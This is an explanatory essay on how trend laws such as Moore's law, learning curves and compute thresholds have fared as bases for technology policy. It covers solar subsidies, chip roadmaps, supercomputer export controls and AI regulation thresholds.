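# The track record of trend-extrapolation laws in technology policy

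## How a trend line becomes a policy argument

A trend law is a regularity in past data that someone projects into the future. The best known is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, first put that interval at one year and later at two. Another is the learning curve, which relates the cost of a product to how much of it an industry has made so far. Governments have relied on such laws when forecasting electricity demand, restricting exports of supercomputers, recommending lengths for encryption keys, subsidising solar panels and, most recently, deciding which artificial intelligence (AI) models to regulate. Some of these trends held for decades, while others broke or continued after they had stopped mattering for the policy.

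### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period, rather than by the same amount. At a rate of g per year, a starting quantity N0 becomes N0 × (1 + g)^t after t years. Its doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, regardless of how large the quantity already is. At 41% growth a year, for example, it doubles about every two years.

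On an ordinary plot, an exponential curve looks almost flat at first and then rises steeply. Analysts therefore prefer a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples (1, 10, 100, 1,000) and a constant growth rate appears as a straight line. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) makes this point about the chart that Moore drew in 1965 from a handful of data points. A straight line is easy to extend, but the logarithmic axis also makes large errors look small.

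Suppose a planner expects a quantity to grow by 40% a year and it grows by 35%. After one year the forecast is less than 4% too high, which nobody would notice. After ten years the planner expects a 29-fold increase and gets a 20-fold one, so the forecast is 44% too high. Popular accounts of Moore's law differ by more than that. MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology* gives the doubling time as 18 months, and Our World in Data gives about two years. Over a decade, the first implies a 100-fold increase and the second a 32-fold one.

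Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled the falling costs of 53 technologies as a random walk with drift. In such a model, each year's change is the average rate plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. The likely forecast error therefore grows the further ahead one looks, even if the average rate is known exactly. A trend law drawn as a single line omits this growing uncertainty.

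### The learning curve

Moore's law has time on its horizontal axis. A learning curve has cumulative production there instead, meaning everything the industry has ever made. The formula is

C = C0 × x^(−b)

where x is cumulative production, C0 the cost of the first unit and b a number that sets the steepness. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so each doubling cuts the cost by the fraction 1 − 2^(−b), which is the learning rate. The pattern also goes by the name of Wright's law, after a 1936 paper on the cost of aeroplanes. Government cost estimators use it routinely. In GAO's *Unit Formulation*, part of a cost guide from the US Government Accountability Office, the example is a curve with a "slope" of 80%: the second unit costs 80% of the first, and the fourth 80% of the second. That slope corresponds to a learning rate of 20%, and readers who confuse the two get the answer badly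 wrong.

The International Energy Agency's *Experience Curves for Energy Technology Policy* (2000) reports a b of 0.29 for worldwide sales of solar modules between 1976 and 1992. Since 2^(−0.29) is 0.82, the learning rate was 18%. The fitted price was $32 per watt at one megawatt of cumulative sales, and so about $26 at two. By 1992 cumulative sales had reached 340 megawatts and the price had fallen to $5.90. Another 18% reduction, to about $4.80, required another 340 megawatts of sales.

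The formula does not give a date, so the predicted year depends on the assumed rate of sales growth. The IEA estimated that solar modules would compete with fossil fuels once cumulative production reached about 200 gigawatts. That would happen around 2025 if sales kept growing at 15% a year, or around 2015 if they grew twice as fast.

If cumulative production grows exponentially, as e^(gt), then the learning curve gives a cost that falls as e^(−bgt), which is an exponential decline over time. The same data then fit "costs fall as the industry builds more" and "costs fall as the years pass" about equally well. The difference matters for subsidies, because a government that buys expensive solar panels early makes later panels cheaper only if the first explanation is right.

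### Training compute

The newest trend laws concern AI. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The similar abbreviation FLOPS means floating-point operations per second, a measure of a computer's speed. A computer that performs 10^18 operations per second reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 116 days.

Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance, rises quickly as methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many tests into a single scale of capability and compares them with data on training compute. It estimates that the compute needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a result that took 10^25 FLOP one year would take less than 2 ×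 10^24 the next.

### The argument, step by step

Put in its barest form, the case for a policy that rests on a trend law runs like this:

1. A series has grown, or fallen, at a steady rate.
2. It will go on at that rate.
3. The series stands for something that matters, such as cheap electricity, military strength or danger to the public.
4. So the government should act now, or write a number into a rule now.

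Even the first step, which looks like plain reporting, depends on which data someone chooses. Mollick (2006), in a history of Moore's law, points out that the chart Moore presented in 1975 contains no chips from 1965 to 1968. Moore wanted to show the most advanced chips manufacturers could make, so he reasonably left out products that fell well short of that. But Robert Noyce, who co-founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the chart in 1977 for a much wider readership without that qualification, and it came to look like a record of uninterrupted growth in chips generally. Mollick writes that the line would have been much less regular with the missing years filled in.

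The second step fails when the rate changes, which can happen even after a long trend. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, traced American coal power back to 1882. The cost of building a plant fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990 and then levelled off. An analyst in 1970 would have had nearly seventy years of decline to extrapolate. The reversal came at least partly from pollution controls, a policy change that could not have been predicted by extrapolating the earlier data. Theory doesn't help predict such changes either. The IEA conceded in 2000 that there was overwhelming evidence that learning curves exist but no theoretical explanation for their shape.

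Progress can also become faster than a trend line predicts. Pretraining loss measures how badly an AI model predicts text before the later stages of its training, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Plans based on the older trend would have greatly underestimated this improvement.

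At the third step, the series becomes a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. Transistors, as Our World in Data notes, matter because of their effect on the speed and cost of computing. The link between a proxy and what it represents can be weak from the start. Construction is only one part of the cost of a coal plant's electricity, and McNerney and colleagues conclude that even if construction became steadily cheaper again, the price of coal, which fluctuates without any long-run trend, would set a floor under the total. The link can also weaken over time. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, a fixed amount of training compute corresponds to a more capable model every year, even when the operations are counted accurately.

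Grant all three steps and the fourth may still not follow. A trend that will continue whatever the government does is a poor reason for the government to pay for it. There is also the matter of how finely the decision depends on the slope. For solar modules the IEA's best estimate was a learning rate of 20%, based on data up to 1997, but the evidence was also consistent with 18% and 22%. These small differences changed the bill, meaning the extra cost of buying modules until they could compete with fossil fuels:

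| Learning rate | Cumulative production at break-even | Extra cost until then |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 150 GW | $40 billion |
| 20% | 200 GW | $60 billion |
| 18% | 600 GW | $120 billion |

All three curves run close together through the historical data. They part company only in the stretch for which someone has to pay.

Judging a policy based on a trend line means asking whether the series continued at the predicted rate, whether it stayed linked to the outcome policymakers cared about, and how much the policy depended on the forecast. A policy can fail even when the forecast is exact, if the series no longer tracks that outcome. A badly wrong forecast may do little harm if officials had other reasons for the policy or revised the figure every year. The IEA advised governments to treat the learning curve as one input to continuous analysis rather than a one-time calculation.

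### Four uses of a trend

The harm a wrong extrapolation does depends on how a government uses it. The least risky use is to forecast a need, such as how long an encryption key must be to withstand the computers of twenty years from now, or how much electricity data centres will use. Officials can correct such a forecast as new figures arrive, but the correction comes too late if they have already built a power station based on it.

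An industry or a funding agency can also use a trend to set a target, which people then work to meet. A subsidy relies on the trend more heavily, because the predicted fall in cost is the benefit that today's spending is supposed to buy. If costs do not fall, the money has been spent without that benefit.

The fourth use is to set a legal threshold, as AI laws in Europe and the United States have done at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP of training compute, respectively. Such a threshold has to sort models correctly for years after it is written, and legislatures amend statutes more slowly than AI developers improve their methods. Of the four uses, this one depends most on the link between proxy and outcome.

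### Trends that people follow and trends that people avoid

Technology forecasts can change the technology they predict, and targets and subsidies are meant to change it. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody describes one way a forecast can do this, borrowing a phrase that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie applied to economics, "an engine, not a camera". Many firms help make each new generation of chips. Each handles a few steps of the process and has to plan years ahead without a full view of what the others are doing. A shared expectation about the pace of progress lets a toolmaker and a chip designer aim at the same date without consulting each other, and each keeps to the schedule because it believes the others will.

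Mody cites a dissenting view from the writer Kevin Kelly, who holds that the materials themselves set the pace, so people can do little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down. The history partly supports both views. Moore told an interviewer that in 1975 he doubted anybody was planning their business around the prediction, so the first decade of rapid doubling is very unlikely to have been a self-fulfilling prophecy. Mollick places the feedback later, once the industry had standardised its products and firms built their production schedules around the curve. Coordination seems a better explanation of why the trend lasted than of why it began.

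Learning curves also involve feedback, since more sales lower the price and a lower price brings more sales. The IEA recognized that this loop can fail to start, because a technology too expensive to sell never gains the experience that would make it cheap. This makes the track record harder to interpret. If a solar forecast came true because governments spent heavily on solar power, it is evidence about solar power with heavy spending, but we can learn little from it about technologies that nobody backed.

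Under a target or a subsidy, firms gain when the series moves along its trend, but a limit gives them a reason to keep the number down even though they still want whatever it represents. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, the tendency of a statistical regularity to break down once someone uses it for control. This can happen without cheating if firms shift their effort to whatever the rule does not count.

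A November 2026 proposal shows the difficulty of turning a trend line into policy. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that AI developers should use perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards, with common limits that they would not cross until they could monitor their models better. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praising perplexity as a research tool but finding drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One drawback, as Lorica (2026) summarizes it in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, is that developers would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results and that perplexity does not capture. They would have considerable room to do so. Lorica notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and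 o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure the leak using models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. No cap existed during the period studied. A cap would give developers more reason to improve the other stages of training, so the leak could well be larger.

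A limit that developers can partly evade may still be worth having. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that developers could game the measure and make progress in other ways, but they support the cap because it would slow development for a time and the standard could improve as its faults were found. That defence assumes someone has the authority to keep changing the rule, which is easier to arrange in an agreement between companies than in a statute.

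## Moore's law in chip policy and economic forecasts

Moore made two forecasts, ten years apart, and neither was the doubling every 18 months that people usually quote. He made the first, which concerned cost, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), while running research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. Putting more components on a chip lowers the cost of each one by spreading the price of the package over more of them. Past a certain number, though, defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. The number that minimized cost per component was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling roughly every year. Moore saw no reason for the doubling to stop within ten years, which gave 65,000 components by 1975.

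Moore drew the line through just five data points, according to the Computer History Museum. He extended it because, he argued, manufacturers could build a 65,000-component chip with the line widths they already used, and needed only engineering effort to raise the share of chips that worked.

Whether the forecast came true depends on what one counts. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in the decade instead of ten, which would mean about 32,000 components. Tuomi is more critical in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002). Moore's example for 1975 was a memory chip holding 16,384 bits, which he plotted at about 32,000 components but treated as having 64,000 in his calculations. Intel dropped the chip within months. Still, 32,000 components is half the number expected from a predicted thousandfold rise, which makes the forecast only one year late. That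 is a good result for a forecast based on five data points, although it describes a memory chip at the limit of the technology. Intel's 8080 processor, from about the same time, had 4,500 transistors.

For his second forecast, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) worked out where the growth had come from. The largest chips had become 20 times bigger since 1959, and finer lines fitted 32 times as many components into the same area. Together these explained a 640-fold increase in components per chip. Annual doubling implied an increase of about 65,000-fold, and Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the chip. He expected the first two trends to continue but thought designers could gain at most another factor of four from the third. He therefore forecast that growth would slow to a doubling every two years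 by the end of the decade.

The factor of 100 is a residual, so Tuomi's complaint applies to it directly. If the calculation starts from 32,000 components, the factor contributed by cleverness falls to 50. Moore's reasoning still holds after this correction. He lowered the rate because one source of growth was running out, which he could not have learned by extrapolating the earlier trend.

### How the claim spread

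Accounts differ on where the 18-month figure came from. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, traces it to DRAM, the main working memory of computers. Manufacturers quadrupled the capacity of these chips about every three years, which is equivalent to doubling it every 18 months, midway between Moore's two rates. Moore, whom Tuomi quotes as saying "I never said 18 months", recalled that a colleague at Intel had combined the two-year rule with rising clock speeds, so by his account the figure described performance from the start.

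The meaning of Moore's law also changed. In 1965 Moore counted the components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, and in 1975 he counted those on the most complex chip. By the 1990s other writers had extended the law to the processing power of a chip, then to computing power in general, and then to the price of computing power. Tuomi points out that each extension needs its own evidence. A computer's speed depends on its memory and software as well as its processor, and its price depends on competition and demand.

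Officials used whichever version of Moore's law was circulating. Tuomi quotes a 1996 World Bank strategy report that described chip density as having doubled "every year or so" for 30 years, and a 2000 European Commission report that described chip "capabilities" as doubling every 18 months. Over 30 years, the first rate gives a billionfold increase and the second a millionfold increase.

Tuomi then compared the popular versions of Moore's law with data on Intel's processors. The first of these, in 1971, had 2,250 transistors, and the Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million. Doubling every 18 months would have produced about 1.5 billion by then. Doubling every two years, Moore's 1975 rate, would have produced about 52 million, which is fairly close. Tuomi objects that the rate varied within the period. The doubling time was about 22 months in the first decade, about 33 months after the 80386 processor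 appeared, and about 54 months within the early Pentium families.

The trend line also depends on which chips are plotted and how they are dated. In 1998 Intel sold a Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors and, a couple of months later, a version with 19 million, because it had moved some memory onto the same piece of silicon. A 16-kilobit memory chip can be dated to 1976, when customers could first buy it, or to its peak in sales, perhaps in 1983, and moving points by seven years can straighten a trend line considerably.

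The claim that quality-adjusted computer prices halve every 18 months was the least accurate. Halving at that rate requires a fall of 37% a year, but studies available around 1990 estimated a fall of 20% to 30%.

Tuomi concluded that Moore's law "never was valid". The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had built long-range forecasts on exponential trends in computing, replied in 2003 by comparing two computers. A machine at MIT in 1967 cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions per second, while one Kurzweil had recently bought for $2,000 ran a billion per second. Kurzweil wrote that neither could have existed if Tuomi were right.

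That does not answer the objection, because two machines 36 years apart can show an enormous average rate of improvement, which Tuomi never denied, but not whether the rate was steady. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* attributes part of the confusion to Kurzweil's fairly loose use of "exponential". The economist Arnold Kling, commenting on Tuomi's paper, thought the data suggested a doubling time closer to three years and that the difference mattered a great deal for predictions as long-range as Kurzweil's. Tuomi also overreached, at least on component counts, since Our World in Data shows transistors per chip doubling about every two years for more than half a century.

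### The roadmaps and SEMATECH

American policy towards the chip industry in the 1980s owed little to Moore's law. It was driven by concerns about foreign competition and national security, and the case for it would have been much the same at any doubling time. Flamm describes how, in 1987, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that American chip makers were losing ground and that this might threaten national security. Japan's government had been funding joint research with its manufacturers since the late 1970s. The US government responded by paying half the cost of SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers with a budget of $200 million a year. SEMATECH rejected the Japanese company NEC when it tried to join in 1988, even though NEC had a factory in the United States.

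The trend became more important in 1992, when SEMATECH, under a new chief executive, set out to shorten the time between chip generations and the industry published its first national technology roadmap. Chip makers and their suppliers worked out together which technologies the next generation would need, when each had to be ready, and which were likely to delay the others. Competitors cannot normally plan together like this, and Flamm thinks a 1984 law that partly exempted research consortia from antitrust rules was important in allowing it.

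Schaller (1996), in *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*, quotes Moore as saying that the law had by this time become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The roadmaps were nevertheless poor forecasts. The 1994 edition forecast a new generation every three years, but the industry introduced the next one a year early, and the 1997 edition moved to a two-year interval. The 1999 roadmap called for a return to a slower pace, but manufacturers ignored it and introduced the next generation in 2001, again after two years.

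Flamm thinks it may be impossible to tell how much of the acceleration the roadmap caused. Pressure from Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers would have been reason enough for American ones to hurry, but the announcement of a faster schedule may itself have led suppliers to prepare for one. The two-year interval continued after federal funding for SEMATECH ended in fiscal 1996, so public money was not needed to keep the faster pace going.

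Governments continued to fund research further from production. Mody notes in IEEE Spectrum that chip makers had been cutting back their own long-range research since the 1960s and leaving more of it to suppliers, universities, consortia and governments. These outsiders could learn from the roadmap what the industry would need. After 1997 the roadmap became international, as industry associations from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined the American one. The 2001 edition contained projections up to 2016, the year the roadmap exercise ended.

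### Chip generations and economic growth

Economists care about what a component costs, and Moore's law on its own does not determine that. A chip with four times as many components could be four times as large and cost four times as much. Flamm supplied the missing link:

cost per component = (processing cost per area of silicon × area per chip) / components per chip

Suppose a new generation arrives every three years with four times the components. Lines are 30% narrower, so each component takes up half the area, and the chip needs to be only twice as large. If processing a given area costs the same as before, the cost per component halves in three years, a fall of 21% a year. Memory designers did better by packing components more tightly, so that chips grew about 1.4-fold per generation instead of twofold. Flamm's results for both cases, and for a two-year interval, are these:

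| | New generation every three years | New generation every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower lines only | 21% a year | 29% a year |
| Narrower lines and tighter design | 30% a year | 41% a year |

From 1974 to 1995, quality-adjusted prices of memory chips and processors did fall by about 30% a year. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Flamm's figure for tighter design itself came from memory chips. In the late 1990s prices fell by more than 60% a year, much faster than any rate in the table. Flamm inferred that much of this fall came from temporary causes, such as fierce competition and shorter product lives, and that the sustainable rate was a little over 40%. An analyst who extrapolated only from the price series would have had no basis for that correction.

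The rate mattered because the American economy had sped up at the same time. In *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy*, an address to the American Economic Association, Jorgenson (2001) attributed a large part of the improvement to cheaper computers and communications equipment. He attributed their falling prices to the shift from a three-year to a two-year chip cycle. Between the early and late 1990s, the amount that industries producing information technology added to annual productivity growth doubled from 0.25 to 0.50 percentage points. Jorgenson misstated Moore's 1965 rate as 18 to 24 months, but this did not affect his calculation, which used measured prices. He also warned against projecting the acceleration indefinitely, because it depended on the two-year cycle and no existing model of the chip market explained why the cycle had shortened.

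In *Projecting Productivity Growth*, Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2002) forecast output per hour for the next decade. They had no theory of the chip cycle, so their forecast used the cycle length from the industry's roadmap, which projected a new generation of chips every two years until 2003 and every three years afterwards.

| Scenario | Chip cycle | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Three years at once | 1.33% a year |
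| Base case | Average of two and three years | 2.21% a year |
| Optimistic | Two years throughout | 2.92% a year |

After ten years, the pessimistic rate makes an hour of work 14% more productive and the optimistic rate 33%. The two rates differ by 1.59 percentage points a year, but only part of that gap comes from the one-year difference in the chip cycle, because other assumptions also change between the rows of the table. By the paper's own formula, faster progress in making information technology directly accounts for only about 0.23 points. Roughly 1.05 points come from how quickly businesses shift their investment towards short-lived equipment such as computers, and the remaining 0.3 from productivity in the rest of the economy. A longer chip cycle would probably slow the shift in investment too, so 0.23 is a low estimate of how much of the gap depended on the trend. Even so, most of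 the uncertainty was about how people would use the chips.

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013) found that chip technology had continued to advance rapidly and that information technology was still adding to American productivity growth, but less than it had from 1995 to 2004. They projected that output per hour would grow about 1¾% a year. This is nearly half a percentage point below the base case in the 2002 paper, although the two papers define output differently.

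### The end of Dennard scaling

For thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster ones. Moore noted in 1965 that shrinking a circuit let it run faster for the same power per unit of area, and in 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM set out the rule in full. Shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor s, and reduce its voltage by the same factor. Its capacitance, the charge it must move per volt, also falls by s, and it can switch s times as fast. The power it uses is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, and so changes by

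(1/s) × (1/s²) × s = 1/s²

The transistor's area shrinks by 1/s² as well, so power per unit of area stays constant. With s at 1.4, a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, each running 40% faster, and gets no hotter.

Dennard scaling, the rule that power per unit of area stays constant as transistors shrink, failed in the mid-2000s because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. At very low voltages, a transistor leaks current even when it is switched off. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else scales as before, each transistor uses as much power as its larger predecessor in half the area, so the heat per unit of area doubles with every generation. To limit the heat, manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds, which levelled off at around 3 to 4 gigahertz.

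Transistor counts kept rising after the trend in clock speed stopped. According to the Computer History Museum, Intel and AMD processors held more than a billion transistors by 2010, up from 42 million in the Pentium 4 ten years earlier. Chip makers used many of these transistors to put several processors on one chip, which speeds up only programs that can divide their work. Whether Moore's law appeared to continue therefore depended on whether people took it to be about transistors or clock speed. The distinction matters for rules written in terms of speed, as the export thresholds for supercomputers were.

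### What it took to stay on the line

Sustaining the steady trend has also required growing research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020) estimated the effective number of researchers in the industry by dividing its research spending by the wages of skilled workers. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Forecasters who extend the trend therefore also assume, usually without noticing, that research effort will keep growing at a similar rate.

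The returns have since become smaller. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began volume production of its 2-nanometre process in late 2025, and says it increases density by about 15% over the previous process for a typical mix of circuits. Moore's rate was 100% every two years. Transistor counts per product are still growing faster than density, because designers join several pieces of silicon in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell AI processor, announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors on two pieces. Moore raised this possibility in 1965, writing that it might prove cheaper to build large systems out of smaller, separately packaged parts.

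Joining chips together does not make each transistor cheaper. At a conference in 2023, Milind Shah of Google presented figures in which the cost per transistor had been roughly flat since the 28-nanometre generation of about 2012. Flamm's calculation assumed that processing a given area of silicon would cost about the same in every generation, which is no longer true. If the 2-nanometre process raises density by 15%, its transistors are cheaper than the previous generation's only if the price of a wafer has risen by less than 15%.

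## Export controls on supercomputers

In the 1990s, American export rules set a level of computing performance above which nobody could ship an American computer to a country such as Russia or China without the government's permission. Officials had to defend that level while the computers on sale grew exponentially faster. Their task was harder than that of someone forecasting Moore's law, who can correct a slightly wrong forecast a year later. These controls are the closest precedent for the laws that now place duties on AI models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute.

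*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the US Commerce and Defense departments, describes how the export-control threshold for supercomputers came about. Until the mid-1980s, nearly every computer sold to a communist country needed explicit approval. Cheap personal computers made that unworkable, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on the first of them. Officials then needed a way to tell a supercomputer from an ordinary machine. The United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, at first kept a list of the ten or so fastest models, then replaced it with a threshold in 1991.

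### How the metric worked

The export threshold used a measure called composite theoretical performance, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula took the number of operations each part of a processor could perform in a second, adjusted for the length of the numbers it handled, and added up the results for all the processors in the machine. Officials could calculate this from the hardware specification without running a program. That was deliberate, because it let licensing staff sort machines quickly and without arguing about software.

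Manufacturers' estimates printed in GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) show that the rating depended mechanically on the type, clock speed and number of processors. Intel's Pentium III scored 2.33 MTOPS per megahertz at 550, 733 and 750 megahertz. Motorola's G4, which could apply one instruction to several numbers at once, scored 6.17 per megahertz. In a server, a single 550-megahertz Pentium III scored 1,283 MTOPS and each additional one added about 1,100, so a machine with eight scored 8,983.

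The formula took little account of how quickly a computer fetches data from memory and moves them between processors, which also affects how fast it solves real problems. Experts from government, industry and universities who met in December 1997 found that actual machines' performance varied by a factor of two relative to their ratings, and they expected the discrepancy to grow.

### A threshold that doubled every 15 months

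By February 1993, the workstation maker Silicon Graphics was building desktop machines that exceeded the original threshold of 195 MTOPS, and an employee asked President Clinton, who was visiting the company, to lift the controls. The administration wanted to raise the threshold to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would not go above 1,500, so the new threshold was 1,500.

In January 1996 the US government divided the world into four tiers for computer exports. Tier 1, which included Western Europe, Japan and other close allies, needed no licence. Tier 2 countries needed one for computers above 10,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Tier 3 held about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and had a lower threshold for military buyers than for civilian ones. Tier 4 countries, including Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy essentially nothing. *High Performance Computers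 and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for Congress, traces the later changes, including those to the tier 3 thresholds.

| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer agreed with Japan |
| 1994 | 1,500 | The same definition, revised |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 (military buyers: 2,000) |
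| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 (military buyers: 6,500 from January 2000) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |

The civilian threshold rose 27-fold in six years, from 7,000 to 190,000. The rise was uneven, though it averaged one doubling every 15 months, which resembles a trend law. The threshold stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years and went up to 12,300 in July 1999. It then rose 15-fold in two and a half years, doubling about every eight months.

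Faster chips explain only part of that rush. The 12,300 figure of 1999 roughly matched a server with eight Pentium III processors, each expected to score 1,750 by the middle of 2000. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the 190,000 figure reportedly matched a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, at 6,500 each. The chips became 3.7 times faster, and officials judged that the market's ordinary server now held four times as many. Together, these changes account for nearly all of the 15-fold rise.

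An automatic adjustment might have avoided both the standstill and the rush. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), which did not represent the main panel, had already called static thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and favoured indexing them. The result would have depended on the growth rate chosen. From 7,000 in 1996, the threshold would have risen to 112,000 by 2002 under the popular 18-month version of Moore's law, but only to 56,000 under Moore's own two-year rate.

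### The floor and the ceiling

Goodman and colleagues argued that the controls rested on three premises: that some important military problems can't be solved properly without a very fast computer, that hostile countries have the expertise to work on those problems, and that governments can stop those countries from getting such computers. If all three hold, there is a range within which a threshold makes sense.

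The lower limit for an export-control threshold is the performance of the fastest computer that governments can no longer control or that countries of concern can build themselves, whichever is faster. A threshold below this limit burdens exporters without denying those countries any computing capability. The upper limit is the performance needed for the least demanding important military application that requires more than the lower limit. A threshold above the upper limit lets countries of concern buy computers that can run that application.

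A computer is harder to control if it is small, cheap in its basic version, sold through dealers and already installed in thousands of places, and if the owner can upgrade it without the manufacturer's help. In mid-1995 the fastest computers that were too hard to control were multiprocessor machines such as the Silicon Graphics Challenge. A buyer could get a basic version, with performance well under the threshold, for a few hundred thousand dollars or less and add processors later. Goodman and colleagues put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS.

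They expected the floor to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They made the nearer forecast without a trend law, by assuming that a computer becomes uncontrollable about two years after it first ships. The machines that would set the floor in 1997 were therefore already coming onto the market in 1995. Their estimates for 1995, 1996 and 1997 were roughly 4,200, 4,800 and 7,600, a rise of 14% in one year and 58% in the next. A constant doubling time fitted to the floor would not have predicted either increase correctly.

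The ceiling came from asking people who did the military work for the smallest computer they could manage with. One group of applications, including acoustic sensor development and some kinds of radar processing, needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS. Another, including battlefield weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, needed at least about 10,000. A threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 would therefore give up little control over military uses and might remain workable through 1996.

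Such a range narrows from both ends over time. The floor rises as ordinary computers improve, and the computing power needed for any given task falls as programmers find better methods, as it does in AI. New and more demanding applications can keep the range open, but Goodman and colleagues found that many applications had already fallen below the floor. A large number of the roughly 600 research and testing applications they examined needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. Controls could no longer restrict the computing needed for basic nuclear weapons design and code-breaking, the traditional reasons for having them. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat the example of the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, which engineers designed on a 958-MTOPS Cray.

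Goodman and colleagues recommended a review at least once a year, since few detailed projections were likely to hold for much longer. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer concluded that the controls were still viable but much weaker than before. High-performance computers had many military uses, but it was getting hard to find one that was extremely important, that a hostile country could carry out, and that still required a computer whose export could be controlled.

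When the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration announced the new study, it congratulated the researchers on having correctly predicted in 1995 that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. But in 1995 they had already put the floor at twice that level, and they had forecast 7,500 MTOPS for 1997. The bureau had tested a much easier prediction than the one they made.

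### What the auditors found

In *Export Controls* (1998), the congressional auditor GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, accepted that the 1995 study had been a key element in the decision to raise the thresholds but found its floor poorly supported. Goodman and colleagues had argued that the cost of tracking computers had become intolerable, but they had not estimated that cost. Their figure for how many installed machines were too many to track ranged from about 200 to several thousand.

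GAO also checked whether tier 3 countries could buy from foreign suppliers instead. Foreign subsidiaries of American companies dominated the market abroad and had to follow American rules, while Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls of their own. Tier 3 countries therefore could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. This doesn't refute the floor, which depended mostly on American machines leaking through dealers and second-hand sales. But when GAO asked government agencies for cases in which a country of concern had upgraded an exported machine in breach of the rules, they had none. The known leaks were simpler, such as exporters illegally sending 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

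The evidence for the other half of the test was weaker. The government had asked Goodman and colleagues to assess what countries of concern could do with faster computers, but they could not, because the government did not systematically collect the information. Officials also could not explain or document why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, a level well below the floor. The Energy Department finished a study of the nuclear risk in June 1998, two and a half years after the thresholds went up. It found that the value of a fast computer depended on the weapon and, even more, on having good data from past nuclear tests, so the same speed was worth more to some countries than to others. A country starting a nuclear weapons program could design a crude bomb on a personal computer. China, which had tested weapons and might have to stop testing, stood to gain the most from faster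 machines.

The relaxation had an immediate effect on paperwork. The government issued 395 computer export licences in fiscal 1995 and 42 in 1997.

When the thresholds rose again in July 1999, the administration argued that computers below the new levels were so widely available that nobody could control them. GAO pointed out that no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". Servers with eight Pentium III processors had only reached the market that summer, and three of the largest sellers said customers needed the manufacturer's help to add processors. GAO recommended defining the terms, but the Commerce Department replied that they required judgement.

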